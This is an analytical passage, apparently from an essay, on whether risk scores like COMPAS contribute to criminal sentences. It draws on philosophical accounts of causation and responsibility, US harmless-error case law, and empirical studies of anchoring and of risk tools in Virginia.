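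This is overdetermination, in which each of two or more causes would have been enough for the outcome alone. One response is to describe the outcome more finely, since without the first marksman's bullet the barrister would have died of two wounds instead of three. Lagnado and colleagues object that such details make no difference to what people want to know, which is who caused his death. (In Zilly's case the finer description is the right one, because people do care about the difference between 18 months and 24.)

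The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a better repair, which is to imagine changes to some of the other factors and then apply the but-for test. If two of the marksmen had held their fire, the barrister's death would have depended on the third, so the third's shot counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to each of the others.

However, not every imagined change is legitimate. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* discusses two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown, but Suzy is the one who broke it. Halpern and Pearl's full definition includes conditions meant to take account of what actually happened, so that Billy does not count as a cause merely because he would have been one without Suzy's throw.

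Horne's assurance is consistent with both cases. The score may have been like one of the marksmen's bullets, one of several considerations that were each enough to lead him to the sentence. Or it may have been like Billy's rock, arriving after the offence and the record had already decided the sentence. Either way, the sentence would have been the same without the score, but in the first case the score was one of its causes. So even if the assurance is true, it does not show that the score contributed nothing.

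### Assassins and the pie fallacy

In joint causation, several causes are enough to produce an effect only when they act together. The philosopher Alex Kaiserman compares it with overdetermination, using three murder cases from Sara Bernstein. In One Assassin, a gunman shoots a victim dead. In Two Assassins, two gunmen fire and both bullets strike at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed the victim, so his death is overdetermined. In Two Assassins (Hardy Victim), both bullets again strike at the same moment, but this victim is so tough that it takes both to kill him, so the gunmen jointly cause his death.

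Michael Zimmerman and Kaiserman both argue that people's responsibility for an outcome depends on their own relation to it: what they did, how freely they did it and what they could foresee. They reject the view that responsibility is like a pie of fixed size, so that a bigger slice for one person means a smaller slice for the others. Zimmerman criticised this view in 1985, and Kaiserman calls it the pie fallacy. In Two Assassins, the first gunman does exactly what he did when he was alone, and his bullet is just as deadly, so he is no less of a murderer because a stranger on the opposite roof also decided to shoot.

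Kaiserman thinks that each gunman in the hardy victim case is somewhat less responsible because neither shot was enough by itself. Zimmerman replies that no shot ever is, because the victim must also not be wearing a bulletproof vest, for instance. Zimmerman sees no reason why it should matter if the other condition is a second gunman's shot. Kaiserman answers that when people assign responsibility, they take normal conditions for granted, such as the absence of a vest, and that a second bullet is not a normal condition.

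Kaiserman seems right that people draw this line, though it is less clear that it should matter so much morally. Even if it should, the hardy victim case does not support the pie view of responsibility. Suppose the second gun had been lying on a shelf and had gone off by accident. The first gunman's shot would have contributed just as much, so he would be just as responsible, even though nobody would be responsible for the other bullet. So the reason his responsibility is reduced is not that someone else has taken a share of it.

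Two people who took part in a decision can each owe a full explanation of what they did, and one person's explanation does not reduce what the other owes. Compensation can be different because the total is fixed. If two people break a window worth $100, the owner should not collect $200, so a court may have to divide the bill.

### The measure of Chockler and Halpern

Chockler and Halpern wanted a definition of causation that could also distinguish close results from one-sided ones. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six supporters made the difference. If the candidate wins 11–0, none of them did, although Halpern and Pearl's definition still counts all eleven as causes. Chockler and Halpern give each cause a "degree of responsibility":

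degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on this cause. In the 6–5 vote nothing has to change, so k is 0 and each supporter gets 1. In the 11–0 vote five other people must switch sides to make it 6–5, so k is 5 and each supporter gets 1/6. Anything that is not a cause gets 0.

The same calculation applies to reasons. Suppose a judge chooses prison, and three considerations favour that choice: a serious offence, a bad record and a high risk score. The score's contribution to the decision depends on how many of the three this judge needed to choose prison.

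| What the judge needs for prison | What must change before the score matters | k | Degree for each factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | Take away both the offence and the record | 2 | 1/3 |
| Any two of the three | Take away either the offence or the record | 1 | 1/2 |
| All three | Nothing | 0 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the judge could truthfully say that the sentence would have been the same without the score, so that assurance rules out only the bottom row. The score gets 1 for the last six months of Zilly's original sentence because, by Babler's account, those months depended on it.

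The table gives the three factors equal weight, which judges rarely do. Imagine a judge who needs six points for prison and gives four to the offence, three to the record and two to the score. The offence and the score total six, so the score would decide the outcome if the record were clean, and its degree of responsibility is 1/2. The record's degree is also 1/2, though it carries more points. If the judge gives the score only one point, it can never change the outcome, so this small change in weight lowers its degree from 1/2 to 0. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition" and considers several alternatives, including weights for the different factors.

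The table also treats the record and the score as independent. But suppose a tool simpler than COMPAS calculates the score from the record alone. A defendant with a clean record would then not have a high score either, leaving only the offence, which is not enough for a judge who needs any two factors. The sentence therefore depends on the record, which gets 1, while the offence stays at 1/2. The judge has counted the record twice, once directly and once through the score, and so has made it decisive without deciding that it should be.

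Kaiserman objects that the measure ranks the two assassin cases in the wrong order. It gives each gunman 1/2 when either bullet alone would have killed and 1 when both were needed, but he thinks the gunmen are less responsible when both were needed. He suspects that Chockler and Halpern have committed the pie fallacy. They do describe responsibility in a one-sided vote as more "diffuse". They also admit that it may feel more diffuse to someone on the winning side of a 100–99 vote than to the only voter in a 1–0 vote, although the measure gives both voters 1.

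The charge is only partly fair. As Lagnado and colleagues point out, the measure lets several people be fully responsible for the same outcome, as in the 6–5 vote. The degrees in the table add up to 1 in the top row, 1½ in the middle and 3 at the bottom, so they are not shares of a fixed total. But a reader who sees only the top row, with 1/3 for each factor, could easily think they are. Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also say that the measure leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives open to them, which a moral judgement needs to consider. The measure is useful for a risk score because it shows how close the score came to making a difference, but it does not show how much of the duty to answer for the decision falls on anyone.

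### The chain from score to sentence

It is tempting to put the judge in the table as a fourth factor, and to ask how responsibility divides between the judge and the score. But a score cannot send anyone to prison. It is a number in a report until a judge reads it and decides what to do, so it can reach the sentence only through the judge's decision:

facts about the defendant → score → judge's decision → sentence

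The judge also learns many of the facts directly, but the score affects the sentence only through the judge. The score and the judge are therefore successive causes, unlike the two assassins, who are parallel causes because each can shoot the victim without the other.

The score's degree in the table varies from 1/3 to 1, but the judge's decision gets 1 in every row, because a different decision would have meant a different sentence. The degrees need not add up to 1, so a score with a degree of 1/3 does not reduce the judge's to 2/3. Lagnado and colleagues find the same pattern in the siege. Each marksman gets 1/3 for the barrister's death, but the barrister's act of aiming the gun gets 1, because none of them would have fired without it.

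The chain also means that the judge cannot use Kaiserman's argument about the hardy victim. Kaiserman thinks people are less responsible for an outcome when what they did was not enough by itself to cause it. But a judge's decision is enough, given the ordinary working of the courts and prisons. Once Babler had pronounced a two-year sentence, it needed no further contribution from the score to take effect.

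Kaiserman discusses chains separately, beginning with the person at the start of one. Someone plants a bomb outside an enemy's house and lights the fuse, which fizzles out. A passer-by who also hates the victim relights it, and the bomb kills him. The bomber seems less responsible than if the fuse had burned properly. The same seems true if lightning relights the fuse, and since lightning cannot be responsible for anything, this suggests that the bomber's responsibility is not reduced because the passer-by takes over some of it. Kaiserman argues that it is reduced because the bomber's act was not enough to kill in either case.

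The law has a related doctrine of intervening causes. In an example Halpern takes from the legal literature, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. The law still counts Anne as a cause of the fire if Bob was careless, but not if he acted out of malice. A judge's sentence is also a deliberate act by a later person, so the makers of a score could use this doctrine in their defence. The defence may not be a good one, and a European court has since ruled on a similar question about credit scores.

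The judge comes later in the chain, and here Kaiserman uses a runaway trolley that is about to kill ten people. A bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a second version, a villain set the trolley rolling because he wanted that one person dead and knew what the bystander would do. Kaiserman argues that the bystander is responsible for the death in both versions, because he acts for the same reason in each, to save ten lives. He may well deserve praise for his choice. Many philosophers disagree with Kaiserman and say that responsibility shifts to the villain in the second version. If the villain instead hypnotises the bystander into pulling the lever, the bystander is not responsible, because he is not acting on any reason.

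A score can influence a judge in either of these ways. If the judge takes it as evidence of danger and decides that the danger justifies a longer sentence, the score has supplied a reason, and the judge is as responsible as the bystander who saw the ten people, even though someone else produced the evidence. If the number raises the sentence without the judge noticing, it acts more like weak hypnosis. Kaiserman allows for mixed cases, in which a reason and a push together are enough but neither would have been enough alone, and he thinks people are then partly responsible. On that view a judge could be less responsible for the extra months (leaving aside the earlier choice to read the score), but only because the judge was responding less to reasons, not because any responsibility had passed to the score.

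Kaiserman stipulates that the bystander in the hypnosis case would have diverted the trolley anyway, for good reasons, if the villain had given him the chance. This doesn't make him responsible for what he did under hypnosis, because he didn't act for those reasons. The same point bears on Horne. The fact that a judge would have passed the same sentence based on the offence and the record alone doesn't show that they produced it.

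Babler's remark in February 2013 suggests that he treated the score as a reason for his sentence. Because he named it in open court, the defence knew what to challenge. It called the tool's creator as a witness and got the sentence reduced by six months. That is roughly how answerability ought to work, and it depended on Babler's willingness to say what had influenced him.

### How people divide responsibility in a chain

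Ordinary judgements about causal chains are less tidy than Kaiserman's. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (Cheung, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In the first, the researchers told 90 people in Britain a story in which Adam instructs Ben to attack a woman and Ben's attack kills her. On average, participants assigned 58% of the causation to Ben and 42% to Adam, and 54% of the blame to Ben and 46% to Adam. Part of this came from the method, because half of the ratings had to add up to 100 and the researchers rescaled the rest to match. However, the order was much the same in the unrestricted ratings, and it held overall in the later experiments.

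The third experiment let people give each man any rating they liked. When Adam had wanted only to injure the woman, 76% of participants gave Ben the highest possible rating as a cause and 33% gave it to Adam. Those figures add up to 109%, so at least 9% of participants must have given it to both. Some people, then, do not treat causation as a fixed total to be divided between the two men. But Cheung and colleagues found that people blamed Ben less when Adam had meant the woman to die, which looks more like reducing one man's share to increase the other's.

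If these results carry over to courts, people will probably see the judge, who acts last, as more of a cause than anything earlier in the chain. But unlike Adam, a score has no intentions that could reduce the judge's share of the blame.

In an experiment closer to the courtroom, people did hold a human reviewer less responsible when an AI system contributed more. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, asked 300 adults about a legal decision that had turned out badly. The participants rated the reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the system had only found and organised documents, 4.44 when it had recommended a decision, and 3.87 when it had done most of the analysis. The pie fallacy could explain the drop. But the reviewers also had less authority and less opportunity to intervene in the versions where the AI did more, and it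 is no fallacy to hold people less responsible for what they could not control. Babler and Horne, by contrast, had full authority over the sentences they imposed, whatever COMPAS contributed.

### Whether causation comes in degrees

Any claim about how much a score contributed to a decision may rest on a mistake. *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) argues that one particular event either causes another or does not, and that causation does not come in degrees.

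Philosophers have proposed rival measures of how much a cause contributes to an outcome. One measures how necessary the cause was, and another how close it came to being sufficient. These two can rank the same causes in opposite orders. Oxygen is more necessary to a forest fire than lightning is, because there would have been no fire without oxygen, whereas a careless smoker might have started one without lightning. But lightning comes closer to being sufficient, because a strike makes a fire likely, while forests are full of oxygen and seldom burn. Other philosophers look at how recent a cause was, or at how much energy it transferred.

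Baron and colleagues accept that all these differences are real and that some of them matter to responsibility. They propose to "cut out the middleman": if one person is more culpable than another because their act was more necessary, we can say so, and adding that the act was more of a cause contributes nothing. Often it is enough to ask how much of the effect each person caused. In an example they take from Carolina Sartorio, several people each release ten litres of toxic liquid near a lake. All of one person's liquid reaches the water, but nearly all of another's evaporates and only a drop gets in. The first person is more culpable because they caused more pollution, not because their act was a cause to a greater degree.

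Babler's statement has this form. He said, in effect, that COMPAS added six of the 24 months, not that it was a quarter responsible for the sentence or a stronger cause than the theft. The defence could contest this claim about the size of an effect, and the judge could correct it.

A defender of degrees might try to combine the various measures into one overall ranking. Baron and colleagues reply with Arrow's theorem, a result about voting which shows that no method of combining several rankings into one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, such as that no single ranking always determines the result. Loomis's case illustrates the problem. The offence was the most necessary factor, since there would have been no sentencing without it, followed perhaps by the record and then the score. The record may have come closest to being sufficient for prison, followed by the score and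 then the offence, a fairly minor driving one. The score was the most recent, followed by the offence and then the record. The offence therefore ranks above the record on two of the three measures, the record above the score on two, and the score above the offence on two, so majority rule produces no overall winner.

The theorem assumes that only the order counts, so it would not apply if all three measures were scored on a common scale and added up. But then someone would have to decide how much necessity equals a given amount of recency, and it is hard to see what could make one answer correct. Baron and colleagues accept that the true theory of causation might imply degrees. They object that nobody needs degrees to assign responsibility, which seems right for criminal sentences.

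Their advice is easiest to follow when the score's effect on a sentence can be measured in months. Prison or probation is an either-or choice, so a judge cannot say how much of it the score caused. The judge could still say how close the choice was and whether a lower score would have changed it.

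## Testing the claim that the sentence would have been the same

Horne estimated that the score added nothing to Loomis's sentence, and Babler estimated that it added six months to Zilly's. Nobody had a way to check either estimate. US federal courts have much more practice with such claims, because federal judges start every sentencing by calculating a guidelines range, sometimes get it wrong, and often say they would have given the same sentence anyway.

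The number is a range of months, such as 70 to 87. A probation officer rates the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal history, and the federal Sentencing Guidelines convert the two ratings into the range. The Guidelines bound judges until a Supreme Court decision in 2005 made them advisory. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, but they may choose a sentence outside it. Unlike a risk score, the range expresses an official view of the right sentence. But judges are free to depart from either number, and either may influence them more than they realise.

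### How an advisory range affects a sentence

Marvin Peugh and his cousin ran two farming businesses in Illinois and defrauded banks in 1999 and 2000. The Sentencing Guidelines at that time set his range at 37 to 46 months. When a judge sentenced him in 2010, newer Guidelines set it at 70 to 87 months, and the judge gave him 70. The Constitution forbids increasing the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. The government argued that an advisory range was no more binding than a policy paper a judge might choose to read.

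Writing for the Supreme Court in *Peugh v. United States*, Justice Sotomayor (2013) rejected the comparison between a sentencing guidelines range and a policy paper. A judge may ignore a policy paper without legal error, but must calculate the range correctly and give stronger reasons for a larger departure from it. She noted that since 2007 judges had gone outside the range without a government request in less than a fifth of cases, and that when ranges moved up or down, sentences moved with them. She wrote that even a judge who departs from the range has used it as a basis for the sentence if the explanation starts from it.

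COMPAS is closer to the policy paper. No Wisconsin judge has to start from the score or justify departing from it, so *Peugh* does not show that scores influence judges as strongly as ranges do. The federal cases are useful because they deal with what a judge says afterwards. Sotomayor accepted that using the wrong Guidelines might be harmless if the record showed clearly that the judge would have imposed the same sentence under the right ones.

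### A mistake that nobody noticed

Saul Molina-Martinez pleaded guilty to being in the United States unlawfully after deportation. The probation office counted his five burglary sentences separately, although he had received them all on the same day and they should have counted as one. This raised his sentencing range from 70–87 months to 77–96. Neither the lawyers nor the judge noticed. The prosecution asked for 96 months and the defence for 77, and the judge chose 77 without saying why.

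The sentence fell within both the mistaken and the correct range, so an appeal court refused to assume that the mistake had affected the sentence and asked for further evidence. Justice Kennedy (2016), writing for the Supreme Court in *Molina-Martinez v. United States*, explained why this was unfair. Judges who follow the range usually say little about their reasons, and the law requires little explanation from them. As a result, there is least evidence of the range's influence in the cases where it probably mattered most. The Court held that a defendant can usually show a reasonable probability of a different sentence just by pointing to the mistake.

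The judge had also chosen the lowest sentence in what he thought was the correct range, which suggests that he meant to give the minimum and would have given 70 months if he had known that was the minimum. A risk score rarely leaves evidence like this because it does not recommend a number of months. If COMPAS made Horne a little more severe, the six-year sentence would not show it.

Kennedy accepted that a judge could show that the range had made no difference, for instance by giving a detailed explanation based on other factors. Justice Samuel Alito agreed that Molina-Martinez should win but objected to predicting what would happen in most cases. He thought new judges, who had never had to follow the Guidelines, might rely on them less.

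### Taking the judge's word

In 2005, Billy Jack Keene helped rob three banks in Alabama. He had helped write a note warning a teller that she would be hurt if she did not cooperate. The judge treated the note as a threat of death, which raised the sentencing range from 84–105 months to 100–125 months, and sentenced Keene to 120 months. The judge added that this would be the right sentence even if the range had been calculated incorrectly.

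In *U.S. v. Keene* (2006), the Eleventh Circuit did not decide whether a note was a threat of death. The appeal judges said they knew the answer would not affect the sentence "because the district court told us". Under the test that later courts took from the case, a mistake in the sentencing range is harmless if the judge says the sentence would have been the same and if that sentence would be reasonable under the range the defendant proposed. The test is meant to avoid sending a case back to a judge who will only pass the same sentence.

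This is a sensible aim, but it depends on predicting what the judge would do at a resentencing. A judge who has announced a ten-year sentence in open court, and has said it is right in any event, will very probably impose it again. That does not show how the judge arrived at ten years the first time. The wrong range may have suggested the figure, and the judge may since have become attached to it. Horne's assurance has the same weakness, because it was better evidence of what he would do at a resentencing than of what he would have done without the score.

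Sending a case back also takes fairly little work, since it doesn't require a new trial. Kennedy noted that only 620 of the roughly 75,000 people sentenced in 2014 had their cases sent back for resentencing because of errors involving the Guidelines or a statute.

### Courts that want a fuller explanation

The court in *Keene* openly encouraged judges to say whether a disputed range mattered. The risk is that judges will say out of habit that it didn't, to protect their sentences on appeal. The Seventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from three Midwestern states, refused in 2022 to accept a judge's bare assurance of this kind. It reasoned that judges would have no incentive to calculate the range properly if a stock phrase were enough. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Samuel Caraway* explains that judges can still "inoculate" a sentence against reversal, but they have to give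 the appeal court enough information to see that the mistake was harmless.

Two recent decisions show what can be wrong with a judge's assurance that the sentence would have been the same. In the first, a judge in Puerto Rico sent Xavier Maldonado-Negroni back to prison for 36 months, the legal maximum, because he had beaten his former partner while on supervised release. The judge put the recommended range at 12 to 18 months, but it should have been 4 to 10. After the judge announced the sentence, the prosecutor asked whether it would have been the same under either range, and the judge said yes.

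In *United States v. Maldonado-Negroni*, Judge Lipez (2025) called the sentencing judge's claim that the sentence would have been the same an afterthought. The sentence was twice the top of the wrong range but nearly four times the top of the right one, and nothing suggested that the sentencing judge had noticed the difference. A judge who says that a sentence would have been the same under another range should at least have considered how it would look under that range. Similarly, a judge who says that a risk score made no difference should be able to say how risky the defendant would have seemed without it.

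Carlos Morilla had laundered drug money through his own bank account. The judge raised his sentencing range for "sophisticated laundering", although even the prosecution said that this was wrong. The judge then announced that the sentence would be the same whatever an appeal court thought of the range. This announcement came too early, because the lawyers had not yet argued about the appropriate sentence and Morilla had not yet had his chance to speak. He received 57 months, the bottom of the range.

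In *United States v. Morilla*, Judge Lagoa (2026) pointed out that the sentencing judge either had fixed the sentence before hearing these arguments or had not finished thinking about it and could not know what it would be. The Eleventh Circuit, which also decided *Keene*, sent the case back.

Other appeal courts still fairly readily accept a judge's assurance that the sentence would have been the same. In July 2026, the Fourth Circuit found that a judge had wrongly treated a drug dealer as a career offender but upheld the sentence because it would have been the same anyway, according to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Criminal Practice* (2026). That month, the Eighth Circuit relied on such an assurance to uphold a sentence without deciding whether the sentencing range was wrong. The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld a 63-month sentence partly because the judge had indicated in the written statement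 of reasons that a mistake in the range would not have changed the sentence.

In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, DuBois and Leisten (2026) asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. The judge who sentenced their client, Titus Coston, wrongly believed that Coston's gun had a large-capacity magazine. The judge put the sentencing range at 92 to 115 months, imposed 115, and said the sentence would be the same if the range was wrong. The correct range was 77 to 96 months. When Coston's lawyers pointed this out, the judge refused to change the sentence and did not mention the correct range. The Fourth Circuit accepted the judge's assurance. But 115 months was the top of the wrong range, and by the reasoning in *Molina-Martinez*, that is some evidence that the judge took the number from that range.

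In their petition, DuBois and Leisten argue that the appeals courts are deeply divided, while the government says they differ mainly in wording. Recent decisions do not fit the petition's division very well. The petition lists the First and Eleventh Circuits as lenient, but they decided for Maldonado-Negroni and Morilla. It lists the Fifth Circuit as strict, but that court accepted the entry in the statement of reasons.

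The government's example is Cornell Slater, who shot two people. Sauer, Galeotti and O'Gara (2025), in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, stress that his judge gave a specific reason for the 288-month sentence: an accomplice who had shot nobody had received 240 months, and Slater deserved more. This is much better than a bare assurance, because the comparison would hold whatever Slater's range was. But it doesn't explain why the judge chose 288 months rather than another number above 240. The judge had also described 288 as towards the lower end of the range, though not at the very bottom, which suggests that the range helped to determine the number.

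### What a sincere assurance proves

A judge who sincerely says the sentence would have been the same without the risk score believes the score made no difference. Saying so also commits the judge to defending the sentence without the score, which makes the judge more answerable for the remaining reasons. How strongly the statement supports the judge's belief depends on how often judges say the same thing when the score did affect the sentence.

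Suppose that the wrong range affected the sentence in 80 of 100 cases. Suppose also that some judges assure the appeal court that the sentence would have been the same. They do so in 18 of the 20 unaffected cases, and in 48 of the 80 affected ones because they did not notice the effect. Of these 66 assurances, 18 (27%) are true. An assurance should therefore raise the court's estimate of the chance that the range made no difference only from 20% to 27%, even though every judge was sincere.

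Now suppose that the court accepts an assurance only if the judge gives a specific reason why the range did not matter, and that judges can give such a reason in 15 of the unaffected cases and 10 of the affected ones. Of these 25 assurances, 15 are true, or 60%. All these figures are invented. Requiring a reason can therefore make an assurance better evidence, but only if judges find it harder to give one when the range did affect the sentence. Experiments on mistaken self-knowledge, discussed later, cast some doubt on this.

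### Errors on Maryland worksheets

Sentences may match the guidelines only because judges agree with them. To distinguish agreement from influence, a researcher needs cases in which the recommended sentence changes while the facts stay the same.

Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), in *Sentencing Guidelines and Judicial Discretion*, examined cases in Maryland, where court staff work out a recommended sentence on a paper worksheet and sometimes make mistakes. A mistake can lead to a longer recommended sentence for one of two offenders with similar crimes and records, but it gives the judge no reason to punish that offender more. If judges still give that offender a longer sentence, the recommendation itself has influenced them.

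The effect depended on the kind of crime. In a working paper on the same research, Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2011) reported that sentences followed both correct and incorrect recommendations more closely for crimes that were rarer and more complicated to sentence. They found no evidence that recommendations directly affected sentences for property crimes, perhaps because judges see so many of them that they do not need the worksheet. A judge who has sentenced hundreds of burglars may therefore be right to say that the recommendation made no difference in a burglary case, but could be wrong to say so about an unusual case.

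The effect on time served seems to have been small, because parole boards offset much of the guidelines' remaining influence. The federal system has no such correction, because Congress abolished federal parole in 1984.

### Dice and anchoring

A judge who follows a wrong total on a worksheet has mistakenly trusted what looks like a proper recommendation. *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), by the psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, tested whether a number would still influence legal professionals who knew it was meaningless. The researchers gave about fifty German lawyers and judges a shoplifting case and asked them to determine the prosecutor's demand in months by throwing a pair of dice, which were loaded to total either three or nine. Participants who threw a three chose a sentence of about five months on average, and those who threw a nine chose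 about eight.

This is anchoring, in which a number seen beforehand pulls a later numerical judgement towards it. The experiment is decent evidence that a meaningless number can influence people with legal training. But it was small and used a hypothetical case, so it is a poor guide to how many months such a number would add to a sentence in a real court.

According to Mussweiler and Strack's explanation of anchoring, people who ask themselves whether nine months is about right begin by thinking of facts that would make it right, such as the shoplifter's earlier thefts. Those facts then weigh more heavily in the final judgement. If so, an anchored judge does not notice the number's influence. The judge can honestly cite real facts from the file as the reasons for the sentence, and on reflection it will seem obvious that those facts would have led to the same sentence without the number.

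Something similar could happen with COMPAS. A score of nine out of ten might lead a judge to dwell on the failed periods of supervision and pass quickly over the steady job. But the score isn't measured in months, so a judge cannot simply adjust it up or down to reach a sentence. The dice experiment therefore supports this possibility only indirectly.

### Testing the Loomis warnings

In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the Wisconsin Supreme Court's cautions about COMPAS. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and gave them fifty real cases for which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. The participants estimated how likely each defendant was to reoffend, said how confident they were, and decided whether to grant bail.

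The warnings changed participants' estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. They also didn't help participants identify the defendants who reoffended. Engel and Grgić-Hlača got essentially the same results when they put the warnings into plain language, and when they added that the machine's predictions were not very accurate.

A person can change their estimate of a defendant's risk without changing their decision. Someone who lowers the estimate from 70% to 60% may still think 60% is too high for bail. A court therefore cannot assume that a caution about the score has worked just because the judge has read it and sincerely feels more doubtful.

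In the main version of the experiment, participants decided each case before they saw the machine's prediction and then decided again. The warnings had no effect, possibly because people who have already made up their minds have little use for the prediction or for a caution about it. So Engel and Grgić-Hlača also ran a version without the earlier decision, and the warnings again had no effect on bail. This makes the explanation less likely, but the order could still matter. The comparison measures the effect of the warnings, and the prediction itself could influence people more when they see it first.

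The researchers also tried stronger measures, telling participants how each case had turned out, paying them for correct answers and adding striking graphical warnings. Participants then followed the algorithm less often, but the drop was mainly in cases where it was closer to the truth. A judge who distrusts a score because of a warning may therefore rely on it less and be wrong more often.

All the participants were lay people, and none had to defend a decision to an appeal court. Judges might take the warnings more seriously, or they might already have discounted the score for their own reasons.

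### Deciding before seeing the score

A score cannot have influenced a decision that the judge made before seeing it. If Horne had written down "six years, for the offence and the record" and filed the note before opening the COMPAS report, nobody would have needed his assurance in 2015 that the sentence would have been the same without the score. The note would have shown that the score was like Billy's late rock rather than one of the marksmen's bullets, because the other reasons had already produced a sentence when the score arrived.

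If the judge writes such a note before hearing the lawyers and the defendant, it has the same fault as the early announcement in Morilla's case. The judge should therefore hear everything except the score, record a provisional sentence with reasons, and only then look at the score. Both sides should have a chance to comment on the score before the judge passes the final sentence and explains any change. A court would have to keep the score out of the main presentence report and, unlike in Loomis's case, the prosecutor could not mention it until the judge had recorded the provisional sentence.

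This procedure can also show how much the score contributed:

change after seeing the score = final sentence − provisional sentence

If a judge writes down five years before seeing the score and then imposes six, the judge has to justify the extra year. Babler could only estimate the six-month difference in his case from memory, nine months after the sentencing. The score may not explain the whole difference, because a judge may have second thoughts for other reasons, including something a lawyer says about the score. If the sentence doesn't change, the score may have had no effect, or it may have kept the judge from reducing the provisional sentence.

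The note also does not prove that the judge's stated reasons were the real ones. It rules out the score as the source of the provisional sentence, but not the defendant's accent or the prosecutor's demand for ten years.

The main drawback is that judges may give too little weight to useful information when it arrives late. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked lay people to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Participants gave an answer, saw the prediction of a computer program that was right about 68% of the time, and then answered again with their first answer still in view. The program's prediction had only a small effect, mostly moving participants towards predicting that the defendant would not reoffend. Participants followed it more only when the researchers paid them to do so, not when the researchers paid them for accuracy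 or told them after each case which predictions had been right.

People may have held on to their first answers because they had already committed to them. The experiment compared answers before and after the advice, so it cannot show whether the same people would have used the program more if they had seen its prediction first. But the worry is reasonable, because a provisional sentence is also a number seen beforehand and may anchor the final one. A judge who has recorded a five-year sentence may also be reluctant to admit that it was too long.

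Reluctance to change a provisional sentence after seeing a risk score would hurt some defendants. Suppose a judge puts a man's risk of reoffending at 60%, provisionally chooses prison, and then learns from a well-tested tool that about 35% of people like him reoffend. A score is most useful in cases like this, because it could keep someone out of prison who does not need to be there. If the judge keeps the provisional sentence, the decision is independent of the score, but the man goes to prison partly because of a mistake that the score could have corrected.

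Judges could admit a change of mind more easily if they recorded their estimate of risk separately from the sentence. It is easier to revise an estimate from 60% to 35% than to announce that one was about to imprison someone unnecessarily, and a judge who revises the estimate but not the sentence would have to explain why. If the score raises or lowers the sentence, the record would also show that, and the judge could no longer truthfully say that the sentence would have been the same.

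## What scores do to judges' decisions in Virginia, Wisconsin and Kentucky

Judges do not normally record a decision before they see the score, so nobody can check whether the score changed the decision in a single case. Researchers can instead compare thousands of decisions made with and without a score, or with and without a recommendation based on one. Studies in Virginia and in Dane County, Wisconsin, found little overall effect, while a study in Kentucky found a large one. The Kentucky study also suggests that a recommendation can change a decision without changing what the judge believes about the defendant.

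### A ticked box in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free up prison beds, the state aimed to keep a quarter of its nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison, and its sentencing commission built a risk tool to identify them. The tool predicts whether someone will receive a new felony conviction within three years. Courts across the state adopted it in July 2002 for drug, theft and fraud cases in which the offender had no record of violence and the sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison.

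A prosecutor or probation officer adds up the points on a worksheet. If the total falls below a cut-off, the officer ticks the cover-sheet box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment", which usually means probation or a shorter jail term. The judge may ignore the recommendation.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges responded to the tool. The clearest evidence comes from people whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. They were nearly alike in risk, but only those below it had a tick. Their 2019 working paper with the same title reported that people just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and that their sentences were about 23% longer. The published article's *Online Appendix* (2023) put the difference in sentence length at about 1.75 months,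 compared with an average sentence of a little under 11 months.

Lawyers, as well as judges, were responding to the score. Most felony cases in Virginia end in a guilty plea, and the lawyers can see the score while they negotiate. The comparison measures the effect of the tick rather than the effect of having a score, because people on both sides of the line had one.

The effect on the whole group was much smaller. Stevenson and Doleac compared eligible offenders with ineligible ones, before and after the state adopted the tool, and found no clear change in the average sentence or in how many people went to jail or prison. But in the working paper, sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of offenders with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest. The commission had meant the tool only to make sentences more lenient, but judges apparently took the lack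 of a tick as a reason to be harsher.

A separate tool for sex offenders had the opposite effect. A high score raised the upper limit of the recommended sentence by 50%, 100% or 300%, and a low score never reduced it. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% overall, because judges became more lenient with low scorers, which outweighed the longer sentences for high scorers.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that shifting nonviolent offenders' prison time from low scorers to high scorers reduced crime, although it should have. One reason may be that the tool was weak, with an AUC of 0.579, where guessing would give 0.5. They built a more complex tool with more information, but it reached only 0.591. Another reason is that judges often declined to follow the original tool.

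### Leniency for the young

Judges in Virginia followed only 44% of recommendations to spare someone jail or prison. They also spared 16% of the people who had no such recommendation. These departures followed a pattern in which age was the largest factor.

Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, while five or more earlier spells in adult jail or prison added only nine. Young people do reoffend more, so this makes sense as a prediction. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because they consider young people less culpable.

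According to the *Online Appendix*, among offenders with the same risk score and recommended sentence, those under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older offenders did. Women's sentences were about 12% shorter than men's, and Black offenders' sentences were about 13% longer than other offenders'. These comparisons also adjust for differences between judges and for a second estimate of risk, so differences in how dangerous the offenders were probably do not explain much of the pattern.

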